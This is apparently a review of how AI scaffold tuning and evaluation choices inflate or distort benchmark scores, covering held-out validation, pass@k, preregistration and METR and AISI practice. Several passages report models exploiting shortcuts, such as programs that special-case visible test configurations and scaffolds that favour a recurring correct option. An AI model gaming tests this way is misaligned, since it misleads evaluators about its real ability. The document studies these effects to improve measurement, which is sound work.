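With the Meta-Harness scaffold, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this recurring option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall score was 60%. LiveMathematicianBench questions have five options, so a program that chose the recurring option whenever it appeared and otherwise guessed at random would average 54%.

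An average score can also hide the harm a tuned skill does on other questions. Jin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a skill that Qwen3.5-9B had written after analyzing its own attempts at LiveMath questions. Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points on the 53 test questions with the recurring option and lost 4.9 on the other 71, so its overall score hardly changed.

An ordinary held-out split misses both shortcuts because it changes the tasks but keeps everything they have in common. The held-out ALFWorld games use the same simulator and the same phrasing, and the LiveMath test questions contain the same option. The held-out score may be a good estimate of the population score on tasks built this way, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of household planning or mathematical reasoning.

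### What validation did and did not fix

Ding and colleagues also tested whether choosing a version by its validation score would help. In 16 Meta-Harness settings, they showed the optimiser each version's average validation score but not the validation tasks or transcripts. They then used held-out tasks to compare the version with the best search score to the version with the best validation score.

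Choosing a version by its validation score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench, but only 0.8 on LiveMath. It improved the result in 10 of the 16 settings and worsened it in the other six. LiveMath's 18 validation questions come from the same pool and share the recurring option, so a version that exploits that option also does well on validation.

In 14 of the 16 settings, the validation-chosen version gained less on held-out tasks than the search winner had gained on search tasks. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that validation doesn't reliably prevent overfitting, but selection bias inflates the winner's search score, so this gap would often appear even if validation had picked the best version every time. The six settings where validation lowered the held-out score are stronger evidence of its limits, although small differences on the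 50 held-out SWE-bench tasks could be due to chance.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, found that validation was usually a reliable way to select skills. They tuned written skills for 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and selected a tuned skill by validation in 11 of them. Nine of those 11 improved results on the test questions. One of the two failures was GPT-5.5 on LiveMath, where the selected skill gained 5.7 points on validation, only two questions out of 35, and lost 6.6 points on the test.

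### How much the percentages depend on judgement

The overfitting share depends on which shortcuts an AI agent finds and a reviewer accepts. Ding and colleagues call it a lower bound because the agent may miss some shortcuts and others may be impossible to remove cleanly. That holds only if every rule they disabled was overfitting, and they do not report whether a second reviewer would have made the same choices.

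The ALFWorld recipes are the most debatable case of overfitting. SkillOpt wrote similar recipes as instructions for Qwen3.5-4B, which still had to choose each action. A new employee's handbook might contain the same kind of advice, and it works on games the optimiser never saw. If a reviewer accepted all the ALFWorld rules as legitimate, the average overfitting share across the 21 settings would fall from 54% to 29%.

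The published shares also hide any overlap between the parts. Ding and colleagues clip the overfitting share to between 0% and 100%, limit the compute share to whatever is left, and assign the rest to the remainder. Suppose a scaffold gains 10 points, disabling its shortcut removes 8, and extra compute alone would have added 6. The three differences are then 8, 6 and −4 points, but the published shares would be 80% for overfitting, 20% for compute and 0% for the remainder. These shares overstate the remainder and understate the effect of extra compute.

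Disabling a rule measures how much the finished scaffold depends on it, but not necessarily how well the optimiser would have done without it. Once an optimiser has found an option that is always right, it is under less pressure to improve the model's reasoning. A search that banned the shortcut from the start might have found such improvements.

### Changing the benchmark around the scaffold

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts by changing how the benchmark presents its tasks. Their method, CHASE, sets a second AI agent, the challenger, against the optimiser.

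1. The optimiser edits the scaffold to raise its score.
2. The challenger proposes changes to details such as file names, the layout of search results or the order of fields in a tool's output.
3. Automated checks reject any change that affects the question, the answer, the available evidence or the scoring.
4. The challenger's best proposal is the one that most reduces the tuned scaffold's gain over the original. Zhu and colleagues test it again on fresh tasks.
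5. If the loss recurs, the change joins an archive. In later rounds, a scaffold must keep its gain, to within a set tolerance, under every change in the archive.

Comparing gains instead of scores matters because a new layout may make the tasks harder for any scaffold. If a change lowers the original scaffold from 60% to 55% and the tuned one from 70% to 65%, the gain from tuning is still 10 points. If the tuned scaffold instead falls to 57%, the gain shrinks to 2 points, which suggests that the tuned scaffold relied on the old layout.

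Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic accounting tasks with known shortcuts. HarnessEvolve, an optimiser that already checks its edits on held-out tasks, gained 11.7 points over the original scaffold on the normal version, but only 3.0 points after the researchers removed the shortcuts. CHASE gained 5.3 points on the normal version and 23.1 without the shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts lowered the original scaffold's score from 82% to 15%. Much of the benchmark's score therefore depended on shortcuts before any tuning.

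The results on real benchmarks are less clear. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents, the first-round scaffold gained 8.2 points on the search questions, but it scored 5.1 points below the original scaffold when the challenger changed the format of the search results. CHASE's final scaffold kept its gain under that change, but it gained only 0.9 points on 76 held-out questions.

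On 21 held-out software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, changing the format of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. With five runs per task, HarnessEvolve's drop is five successes out of 105 runs. The comparison also favours CHASE, because CHASE's scaffold was selected to withstand this change and HarnessEvolve's was not. A fairer test used 90 OfficeQA questions from documents that were not used in tuning. CHASE scored 30.4%, the original scaffold 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%.

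Zhu and colleagues also offer a useful test for disputed rules. A scaffold may rely on anything that solving the task requires, such as what a document contains or what a tool does, but not on a feature that just happens to go with the right answer in this release of the benchmark. Writing "Answer: C" so that the scorer can read the choice is legitimate, while preferring C because it is often correct is a shortcut. By this standard, an ALFWorld scaffold may use the fact that a fridge cools things, but it should not contain code that breaks when the instructions are reworded.

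CHASE would not have caught the LiveMath shortcut because its checks forbid changes to questions and answers, so the recurring option would have stayed in place and still been correct. A person or program had to read the scaffold to find the shortcut.

### Code that recognises the test

Reading the code has limits too, as Gallego's searches for faster graphics programs show. The models weren't told to game the test, but many of their programs contained what Gallego calls fingerprints, pieces of code that treat the tested configurations specially. Banning them in the task description didn't help. One task forbade building configuration values into the program as constants. Opus 4.7's program instead read the value at run time, which the rule allowed, and used a fast method if the value was 2, as it was in every visible test. This was the program that ran eight times as fast as the original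 on the visible configurations and slower than the original on the hidden one.

A simple text search would find that line, but it would miss another Opus 4.7 program, which doubled the speed of a multiplication task without testing for any particular configuration. The model had rewritten a routine that each thread (one strand of parallel work) used three times in the visible mode. In the hidden mode, each thread used it 15 times, which overloaded the chip's fastest memory and slowed the program to about a third of its original speed.

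Gallego examined all 16 programs that failed to carry over their gain. Besides the nine tuned to visible configurations, two gave wrong results on the hidden configuration, and three used a general strategy that suited only the visible data or sizes. The last two had no room to improve, because the original program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the hidden configuration. The 30% failure rate thus includes some harmless cases. On the other hand, the four programs with special code for a hidden configuration named in the task description were counted as successes. About as many programs passed when Gallego reran the searches without the names, so naming the configuration did not usually decide the outcome. It did matter for one task, where GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.3 times the original's speed on the hidden configuration with the name and at 0.68 times without it.

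Gallego ran each search once, on one type of chip, so the failure rate is only a rough estimate. In a repeat of the search that produced the fast method for the value 2, Opus 4.7 wrote a different special case, and the new code lost almost exactly as much speed on the hidden configuration as the original had.

A scaffold can also contain rules that suit the tasks it was tuned on but not others. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to tune one scaffold for three text-classification tasks, including LawBench, where a legal case can involve several charges. The scaffold chose its prompt according to the number and length of the possible labels, and one of the prompts allowed several labels per answer. On Banking77, which was not used in the tuning, the scaffold chose that same prompt, although each customer message has exactly one correct label. It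 then gave two labels for some messages, and the scorer marked those answers wrong.

### More frequent successes or new ones

Even when a gain doesn't come from shortcuts, the model may be succeeding more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes, or it may be solving tasks it could not solve before. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these by running each scaffold 64 or 128 times per task and comparing pass@k for different values of k.

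If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the chance that k attempts drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with 16 successes in 64 attempts contributes 25% to pass@1 and 69% to pass@4. Averaged over tasks, pass@1 shows how reliable the scaffold is, and pass@64 shows how many tasks it can solve at all.

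On 100 LawBench cases, tuning raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 18.9% to 44.0%, but its pass@64 rose only from 53% to 56%. The tuned scaffold solved 49 of the 53 cases that the original had solved at least once, plus seven new ones. More frequent success on those 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points of improvement in pass@1. The seven gains and four losses are too few to show that tuning expanded the range of cases the model can solve.

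With the original scaffold, the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 28.0% with one attempt and 60% with 64. The tuned small model would therefore rank well ahead of it on single attempts but behind it with more than about ten. The tuned scaffold benefits someone who needs one dependable answer, but a safety evaluator asking whether the model can ever do a task would have learned almost as much by running the original scaffold many times.

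Large values of k give credit for lucky guesses. Banking77 has 77 labels, so 64 random guesses would include the correct label 57% of the time. A scaffold that makes the model's answers more consistent can therefore lower pass@64 without making the model less able. On Banking77, the tuned scaffold's pass@64 was 11 points below the original's, but its pass@1 was lower too, so greater consistency can't be the whole explanation.

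Tuning has more scope to make new tasks solvable when the agent can look for information. On a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold searched for the same question twice and never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. The tuned scaffold used a name from its first search as its second query. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

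Such cases did not produce a clear gain on the hardest HotpotQA questions. Within 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 41 with the original scaffold and 29 or 30 with the tuned ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 32. Kim and colleagues then tuned a scaffold mainly on hard questions. It succeeded more often on a single attempt but still solved only 30 of the 41 within 128.

AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, gave better evidence that tuning a scaffold can let a model solve new tasks. GPT-OSS-120B solved 52 of the 63 hardest tasks at least once with the original scaffold, 56 with one tuned scaffold, and 58 with the other. It also solved 58 with the original scaffold when set to reason for longer.

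## Methodological studies: unrecorded choices and preregistration

Besides choosing the scaffold, evaluators decide things such as how long the model may reason, how to read its answers, what to do with crashed runs and which tasks to leave out. Their reports often describe only their final choices. Psychologists and statisticians have shown that such choices can produce false findings even when a researcher runs only one analysis.

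### One analysis, many possible analyses

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) makes its argument about p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

1. A p-value refers to data sets that chance could have produced but didn't. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with each of them.
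2. A scientific hypothesis usually fits many statistical tests. If a theory predicts that context affects test scores, an effect in men only, in women only or in everyone would all support it.
3. Researchers often settle the details after seeing the data, and they pick whatever seems sensible for those data.
4. With different data, a different test would have seemed just as sensible, and it might also have given a significant result.
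5. So when there is no effect, the chance of a significant result is above 5%, even though the researcher runs only one test.

Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good scaffolds on a set of coding tasks and an equally large set of mathematics tasks. The evaluator looks at both differences and tests only the larger one for significance, but could have explained either. At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A second evaluator who tested both differences and hid the failure would have the same error rate. A complete log of every analysis would reveal the second evaluator's hidden test but not the first evaluator's error, because the first evaluator ran only one test and reported it.

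Gelman and Loken use "fishing" to mean running many tests and reporting the best result, and they regret that their earlier criticism seemed to accuse researchers of it. In their notation, y is the data, φ is the set of analysis choices and T is the test. A test fixed in advance is T(y; φ). On a forking path, the choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)).

One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a 2013 study which reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken accept the clothing researchers' reply that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, but point out that the hypothesis did not settle which days or colours to count.

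Nobody can observe what a researcher would have done with other data, so the argument can't show how wrong any particular p-value is. Gelman and Loken also say that the problem would be minor with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. A 5-point gain on 100 tasks is a small effect, measured imprecisely on a small sample.

### Simulated false-positive rates

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with 20 people per group and no real effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

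| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or for how gender changes the effect | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A stopping rule alone can produce many false positives. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests after each addition, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time.

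Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, with 20 students, in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). They used the same kinds of freedom to get this absurd result. The simulated rates are for a researcher who accepts any significant result the four choices produce, so they are an upper bound for someone who follows a single path through those choices. But real studies also involve many choices that the simulation omitted.

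### The same choices in a model evaluation

Each choice below has at least two options that an honest evaluator could defend.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | The benchmark's usual limit | A limit that few runs reach |
| Retries | One attempt | A second attempt after a malformed answer |
| Answer parsing | Accept only the requested format | Accept any answer a person could recognise |
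| Crashed runs | Count them as failures | Run them again |
| Task exclusions | Keep every task | Drop tasks with faulty tests |
| Judge model | The one the benchmark's makers used | A newer and stronger one |
| When to stop tuning | After a set number of rounds | When the score looks good |

Suppose an agent clearly passes 54 of 100 tasks. Another four runs crashed, and two of them would pass if rerun. Three answers are right but in the wrong format. Four runs hit the token limit, and three of them would pass with a higher one. Five other failed tasks have faulty tests. If the evaluator counts all of these as failures, the score is 54%. If the evaluator reruns the crashes, accepts the misformatted answers, raises the token limit and excludes the tasks with faulty tests, the score is 62 out of 95, or 65%. These four two-way choices give 16 ways to score the agent without any change to the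 scaffold. All seven choices in the table give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, or 3⁷ = 2,187 if each has three options.

The choices can also make one of two equally good scaffolds look better. Suppose switching options on any one choice changes the measured difference by a random amount, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator takes whichever option favours the new scaffold, each choice adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, and seven independent choices add 5.6. If the difference had a standard error of 5 points to begin with, the chance of a significant gain for the new scaffold rises from 2.5% to about 24%. The evaluator can cause this without computing all 128 results, by settling each question after noticing which scaffold the answer would help.

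### How far such choices move real scores

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI measured the effects of token limits and retries by running six models on five benchmarks with one scaffold. The table compares the usual published token budget with a larger one, and a first answer with repeated answers. Gains are in points, averaged over models.

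| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 14.4 |

The larger budget was ten times the usual one for FrontierMath and about 80 times for Humanity's Last Exam. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro it was less than twice as large, which may partly explain the small gains there. On the first two benchmarks the effect varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Even without that feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was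 correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

Gains from a higher token limit are real, because a model that solves more problems with ten times the tokens can solve them when given that many. The results are misleading when someone sets the limit after seeing the scores, or compares a new scaffold at a high limit with an old one at a low limit.

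A decision about unreadable answers can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested how much the prompt's wording matters on MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the answers to it ran out of tokens before they finished, and scoring these as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The exclusion is easy to defend, but a reader who didn't know about it could not tell how much the result depended on it.

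The choice of judge model matters most where scoring is subjective. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agent leaderboards would rank models the same way under other scaffolds. It estimates the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Depending on the benchmark, that share was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which complete system to use without reliably showing which model is better.

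Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scaffolds. Nine of their benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for single benchmarks are rough. Messing finds a similar problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published error margins separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none is clearly separated when the margins also allow for the choice of tasks and scaffold.

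### Reporting every defensible path

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the open decisions and the defensible options for each, removes combinations that make no sense, runs the rest, and publishes the full distribution of results. A specification curve plots these results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath, to show which decisions affect the results.

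For the agent in the example above, the report would give 16 scores, ranging from 54% to 65%, instead of one. Changing the parser or the exclusions only requires rescoring saved answers, but raising the token limit requires new runs.

Multiverse analyses can show that a published result is fragile. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) took the data from a published study and varied nine decisions. Only six of the 3,072 resulting analyses reproduced the original findings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it, as it does people's. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong effect, no effect, or the opposite effect.

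The fraction of six out of 3,072 depends on which options the researchers listed, so it is not the probability that the original finding is right. One poor option for an important choice can invalidate half the paths. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes this as a lasting difficulty, since a researcher can rationalise the list of "reasonable" options afterwards just as easily as a single choice. The list may also omit things that affect the results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study in which many teams analysed the same question, and the differences that the organisers could identify between the analyses left 95% of the variation in results unexplained.

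Averaging over the paths is also a mistake when they measure different things. For example, a report should give the score with 64,000 tokens and the score with 5 million separately.

### Fixing the choices beforehand

Preregistration removes researchers' freedom to make these choices after seeing the results, because they publish a dated plan with their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers report the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, token and retry limits, rules for malformed answers and exclusions, the judge's prompt, and how many prompts they tried during piloting. The plan may include rules for later decisions, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. It may also specify a multiverse analysis and how to combine the results.

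Some economists have argued that preregistration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because cost used to limit how many setups researchers could try. A more serious problem is that researchers can search first and register the winning setup afterwards. Asking for the pilot history helps only if they answer honestly. Preregistration also can't correct a benchmark score that is already inflated, because committing to an analysis after weeks of tuning on the same 100 tasks doesn't remove the upward bias from that tuning.

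### Xu and Chen's four studies

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, applied preregistration to scaffold tuning. They began with a tuning result that had gone wrong. An automatic search for a better scaffold around a small model trained on ageing biology had found a "rescue", in which the scaffold resent the question with reasoning switched off if the model had used up nearly all its tokens while reasoning. The gain held up on a second set of questions.

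An audit then found that the starting setup had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions. Switching reasoning off from the start, which the search had never tried, did about as well using less than half the tokens. The audit also found that the program had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. The second set of questions could not expose this, because the same program ran both sets.

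For the first two studies, Xu and Chen fixed their rules before touching the replication and test questions. They compared reasoning switched off with reasoning under a limit of 512 tokens, and split the change in score into three parts:

- correct answers to questions where only the new setting gave a readable answer
- the change on questions where both settings did
- correct answers lost because only the old setting gave a readable answer.

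For one model on GSM8K, the total gain of 10.8 points split into +19.7, −3.6 and −5.3. The new setting did slightly worse on questions where both settings gave readable answers, so the whole gain came from questions where the old setting had given none. Under the study's preset rule, newly readable answers dominated the gain in 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In three of these, the short limit had left so few readable answers that this result was almost guaranteed. The split also doesn't prove that the model already knew those answers, since it generates different text under each setting.

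In the second study, GEPA tuned prompts for Qwen3-14B on questions about people's age and survival. Accuracy rose from 20.3% to 54.0% in one search and 54.5% in another, and by 30 and 32 points on the replication questions. The best constant answer, which ignores the details of each case, would have scored 53.9%. On the questions about ten-year survival, the tuned model answered "yes" at least 94% of the time. Tuning did help, since the untuned model had given a readable answer to only 56% of the questions, but Xu and Chen could not detect any advantage over a constant answer. Their margin of error does not rule out an advantage of about 2 points.

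Xu and Chen also introduced known defects into the pipeline, one at a time, to see whether replication would reveal them. They counted a distortion as reproduced if it exceeded 5 points in the same direction on both sets of questions and its size differed by less than 5 points between the sets. This happened in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. With Qwen3-14B, for example, a faulty answer key lowered the score by 9.7 points on one set and 9.0 on the other, so a replication would have confirmed the wrong score. The count is less informative than it sounds, because in seven of the nine cases the size of the distortion followed directly from how they had built the defect. Seven of the other 11 cases were inconclusive, and failure to reproduce a distortion doesn't mean anyone would have noticed the defect.

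The third study found gains that survived these checks. On sentences from financial news, the tuned prompts for two small models beat both the untuned setting and the constant answer by more than 11 points. On forecasting questions, the tuned prompts again scored within a point of the constant answer on the test set. That benchmark had 977 test questions, and the selection rule required 1,000, so Xu and Chen treated the result as exploratory. Without a rule written beforehand, few people would have objected to including the result.

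The fourth study tested whether an uneven mix of answers in the search tasks pushes tuning towards the majority answer. The results were in that direction for all four combinations of model and benchmark, though one of the four intervals included zero. Xu and Chen had planned to compute digital fingerprints of all the requests and log them before the first replication run. Instead, each run computed and saved its own fingerprints just before it sent its requests. They recorded this deviation after they had read the results, when an independent review pointed it out. Under their own rules, any deviation made the whole study descriptive, so five claims that had met their criteria lost their confirmatory status, though no numbers changed. The delay gives no reason to think that the estimates are wrong, but it removes one way to check that the requests were fixed in advance.

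### Exploring on some tasks and confirming on others

Elicitation looks like a bad fit for preregistration. An evaluator reads failures to find problems that nobody foresaw, so can't list the edits in advance. Gelman and Loken similarly say that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because they learned so much by looking at the data.

Where new data are easy to get, they propose doing two experiments, an exploratory one and then one that follows a fixed plan. They describe a team of psychologists who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, the team repeated the study on a new sample, which should have given them a 99% chance of confirming the effect, but the p-value was 0.59.

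A model evaluator can do the same with development and held-out tasks. After tuning, the evaluator freezes the scaffold, writes down the token limit, the parser, the judge and the rules for crashes and exclusions, and then runs the held-out tasks. The plan only has to describe this last run, so the evaluator doesn't need to predict the edits made during tuning.

If the held-out transcripts show that a tenth of the runs hit the token limit, the evaluator can raise the limit and report a second score, labelled exploratory. A safety evaluator may care more about the second score because it may be closer to the most the model can do, but confirming it would take another set of unused tasks.

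## Evaluators' practice: overestimates and underestimates

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities also tune scaffolds. They have to worry about scores that are too low as well as too high, because a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless.

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that does such testing, measured the gains from its own tuning. The models it used are long out of date, but the study is still a good example of held-out testing. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, from repairing a faulty server to estimating unknown quantities, and left out any task it had used while developing its agents.

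With METR's simplest scaffold, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools solved 30%. METR then added better tools, rewrote the prompts and had a second model pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%.

The last two scores each have a 95% margin of error of 6 points. If their errors are independent, the 8-point gain has a margin of about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. Some of the gain may have come from extra compute, since the final scaffold generated eight candidates per step.

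Holding the tasks out prevented overfitting, but METR had also dropped some task families because a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded on the tasks it tried in them. METR points out that this selection may exaggerate the differences between agents, because it favours tasks at the difficulty where those differences show.

### Which failures to fix

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) tells evaluators to improve an agent on a development set and then run it on test tasks. It separates spurious failures, which are weak evidence of the model's ability, from real ones. Evaluators may still correct spurious failures at test time by counting the run as a success, patching the problem by hand, or fixing the cause and rerunning the task. They should try to reduce real failures on the development set, but must accept any that remain in the test.

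This rule allows an evaluator to repair a broken tool without tuning on the test set, but it can only raise the score because it applies only to failures. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 test tasks and a reviewer decides that six of the failures were spurious. The score becomes 56%. If the reviewer checked the passes just as carefully and found three that exploited a faulty test, the score would be 53%.

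In more recent work, METR checked for both underestimates and overestimates. METR (2026) compared its usual scaffolds with two that AI companies had built for their own models. It also rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. Finally, it automatically scanned all the runs for cheating, and a person reviewed the flagged runs.

### METR's scaffolds and the companies' own

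METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the current series as version 1.1, which uses the same method as the March 2025 original and a larger set of tasks. Most of the measurements use one of two general scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe prompts for advice before each step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one rated highest.

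Critics suspected that METR's scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, underestimate the models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 with both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 with both Triframe and Codex. It compared the results using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much a result varies. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but neither difference is statistically significant.

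The way METR looked for errors makes this result more convincing. It inspected tasks where the companies' scaffolds did much worse than its own, so any corrections could only help the companies' scaffolds. It also gave Opus 4.5 with Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

On the other hand, preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so METR's side of the comparison had the better of the two scaffolds for each model. If METR chose the scaffolds by score, and the two were equally good with independent errors, this would add about 0.56 standard errors to METR's scores. METR also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better with the Codex scaffold.

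The companies' scaffolds may have failed to win partly because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. Tuning a scaffold for one way of working may therefore not help with another, even when both involve programming.

### AISI's protocol

AISI has a checklist for elicitation experiments in all its main areas of risk, including cyberattacks and criminal misuse. Researchers have to choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also have to keep test data from leaking into development and allow for differences between the tasks used for tuning and for testing.

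Researchers following the checklist should also tune thoroughly by finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model can use its tools, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. AISI has them report both negative and positive results internally, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Such a record would also show how many variants researchers tried to get the winning score, the number needed to estimate selection bias.

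AISI uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a single model can have several relevant scores. A simple prompt may show what a novice could get from the model, while a system of several cooperating agents may show what a well-funded group could do with it.

### The case for heavy tuning

The two kinds of error can have very different consequences. An overestimate may delay the release of a harmless model or lead a company to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, while an underestimate may lead the company to release a model that helps someone carry out an attack.

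An evaluator can allow for this without tuning on the test set. If each point of underestimation is nine times as bad as each point of overestimation, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the 90th percentile of the plausible values. For a scaffold that solves 50% of 100 held-out tasks, with a standard error of 5 points, that is about 56%. The evaluator can also add a margin for future improvements in elicitation, as METR suggests in its example evaluation protocol.

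An inflated score is a poor substitute for a safety margin, because the size of the selection bias depends on the number of tasks and the number of prompt and scaffold variants tried, not on how serious a mistake would be.

A better argument for tuning on the task itself is that a real attacker may do the same. Someone trying to break into a particular server doesn't need a scaffold that works on other servers, and can keep changing the scaffold until the attack succeeds. A test that allows task-specific tuning and repeated attempts may estimate this attacker's chances better than a single run with a general scaffold.

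But the attacker must also get similar feedback. In the Terminal-Bench experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, repeated refinement worked much better when the benchmark's own tests checked every attempt than when the model judged its own work. An attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but a person following a model's advice on a long laboratory procedure may learn of a mistake only weeks later, if at all.

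Even general changes to a prompt and scaffold can make a large difference. In experiments published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems. It wrote instructions for a smaller model, which composed the poems. Claude then had some of them rated and revised the instructions, within a fixed budget of ratings. Two changes together roughly doubled its final score at every budget. One was a prompt with general advice on searching and an assurance that the task was learnable. The other was a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh one each time it submitted an answer, and gave the new agent the old one's files and a summary.

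Telling the same agent to keep working was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it eventually declared that there were no improvements left to find, and on average these runs had used less than half of their budget.

The researchers compared methods on the same five judges that they used for the headline result, but choosing among a handful of methods is unlikely to double a score by luck. The prompt is a bigger concern, because in one sentence of it they told the agent that a nearly perfect solution existed and roughly what it would score. Someone working on a new problem often wouldn't know this. With GPT-5.5, that sentence alone tripled the score at one budget.

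### When a tuned score is an upper bound

The best score from weeks of tuning is an upper bound on what a model can do only if it exceeds the tuned variant's population score by at least as much as better elicitation could still raise that population score. An evaluator can estimate the excess with held-out tasks, but the possible gain from better elicitation depends on scaffolds that nobody has tried yet.

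H can be very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these puzzle games with the official scaffold. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. A few points of selection bias in the original score would have offset only a small part of the difference.

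Maximum settings don't guarantee the best result either. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. They also found that one benchmark's instruction not to guess lowered some models' scores. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

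Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two bounds that evaluators may want. Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper bound on what people could get a model to do through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing.

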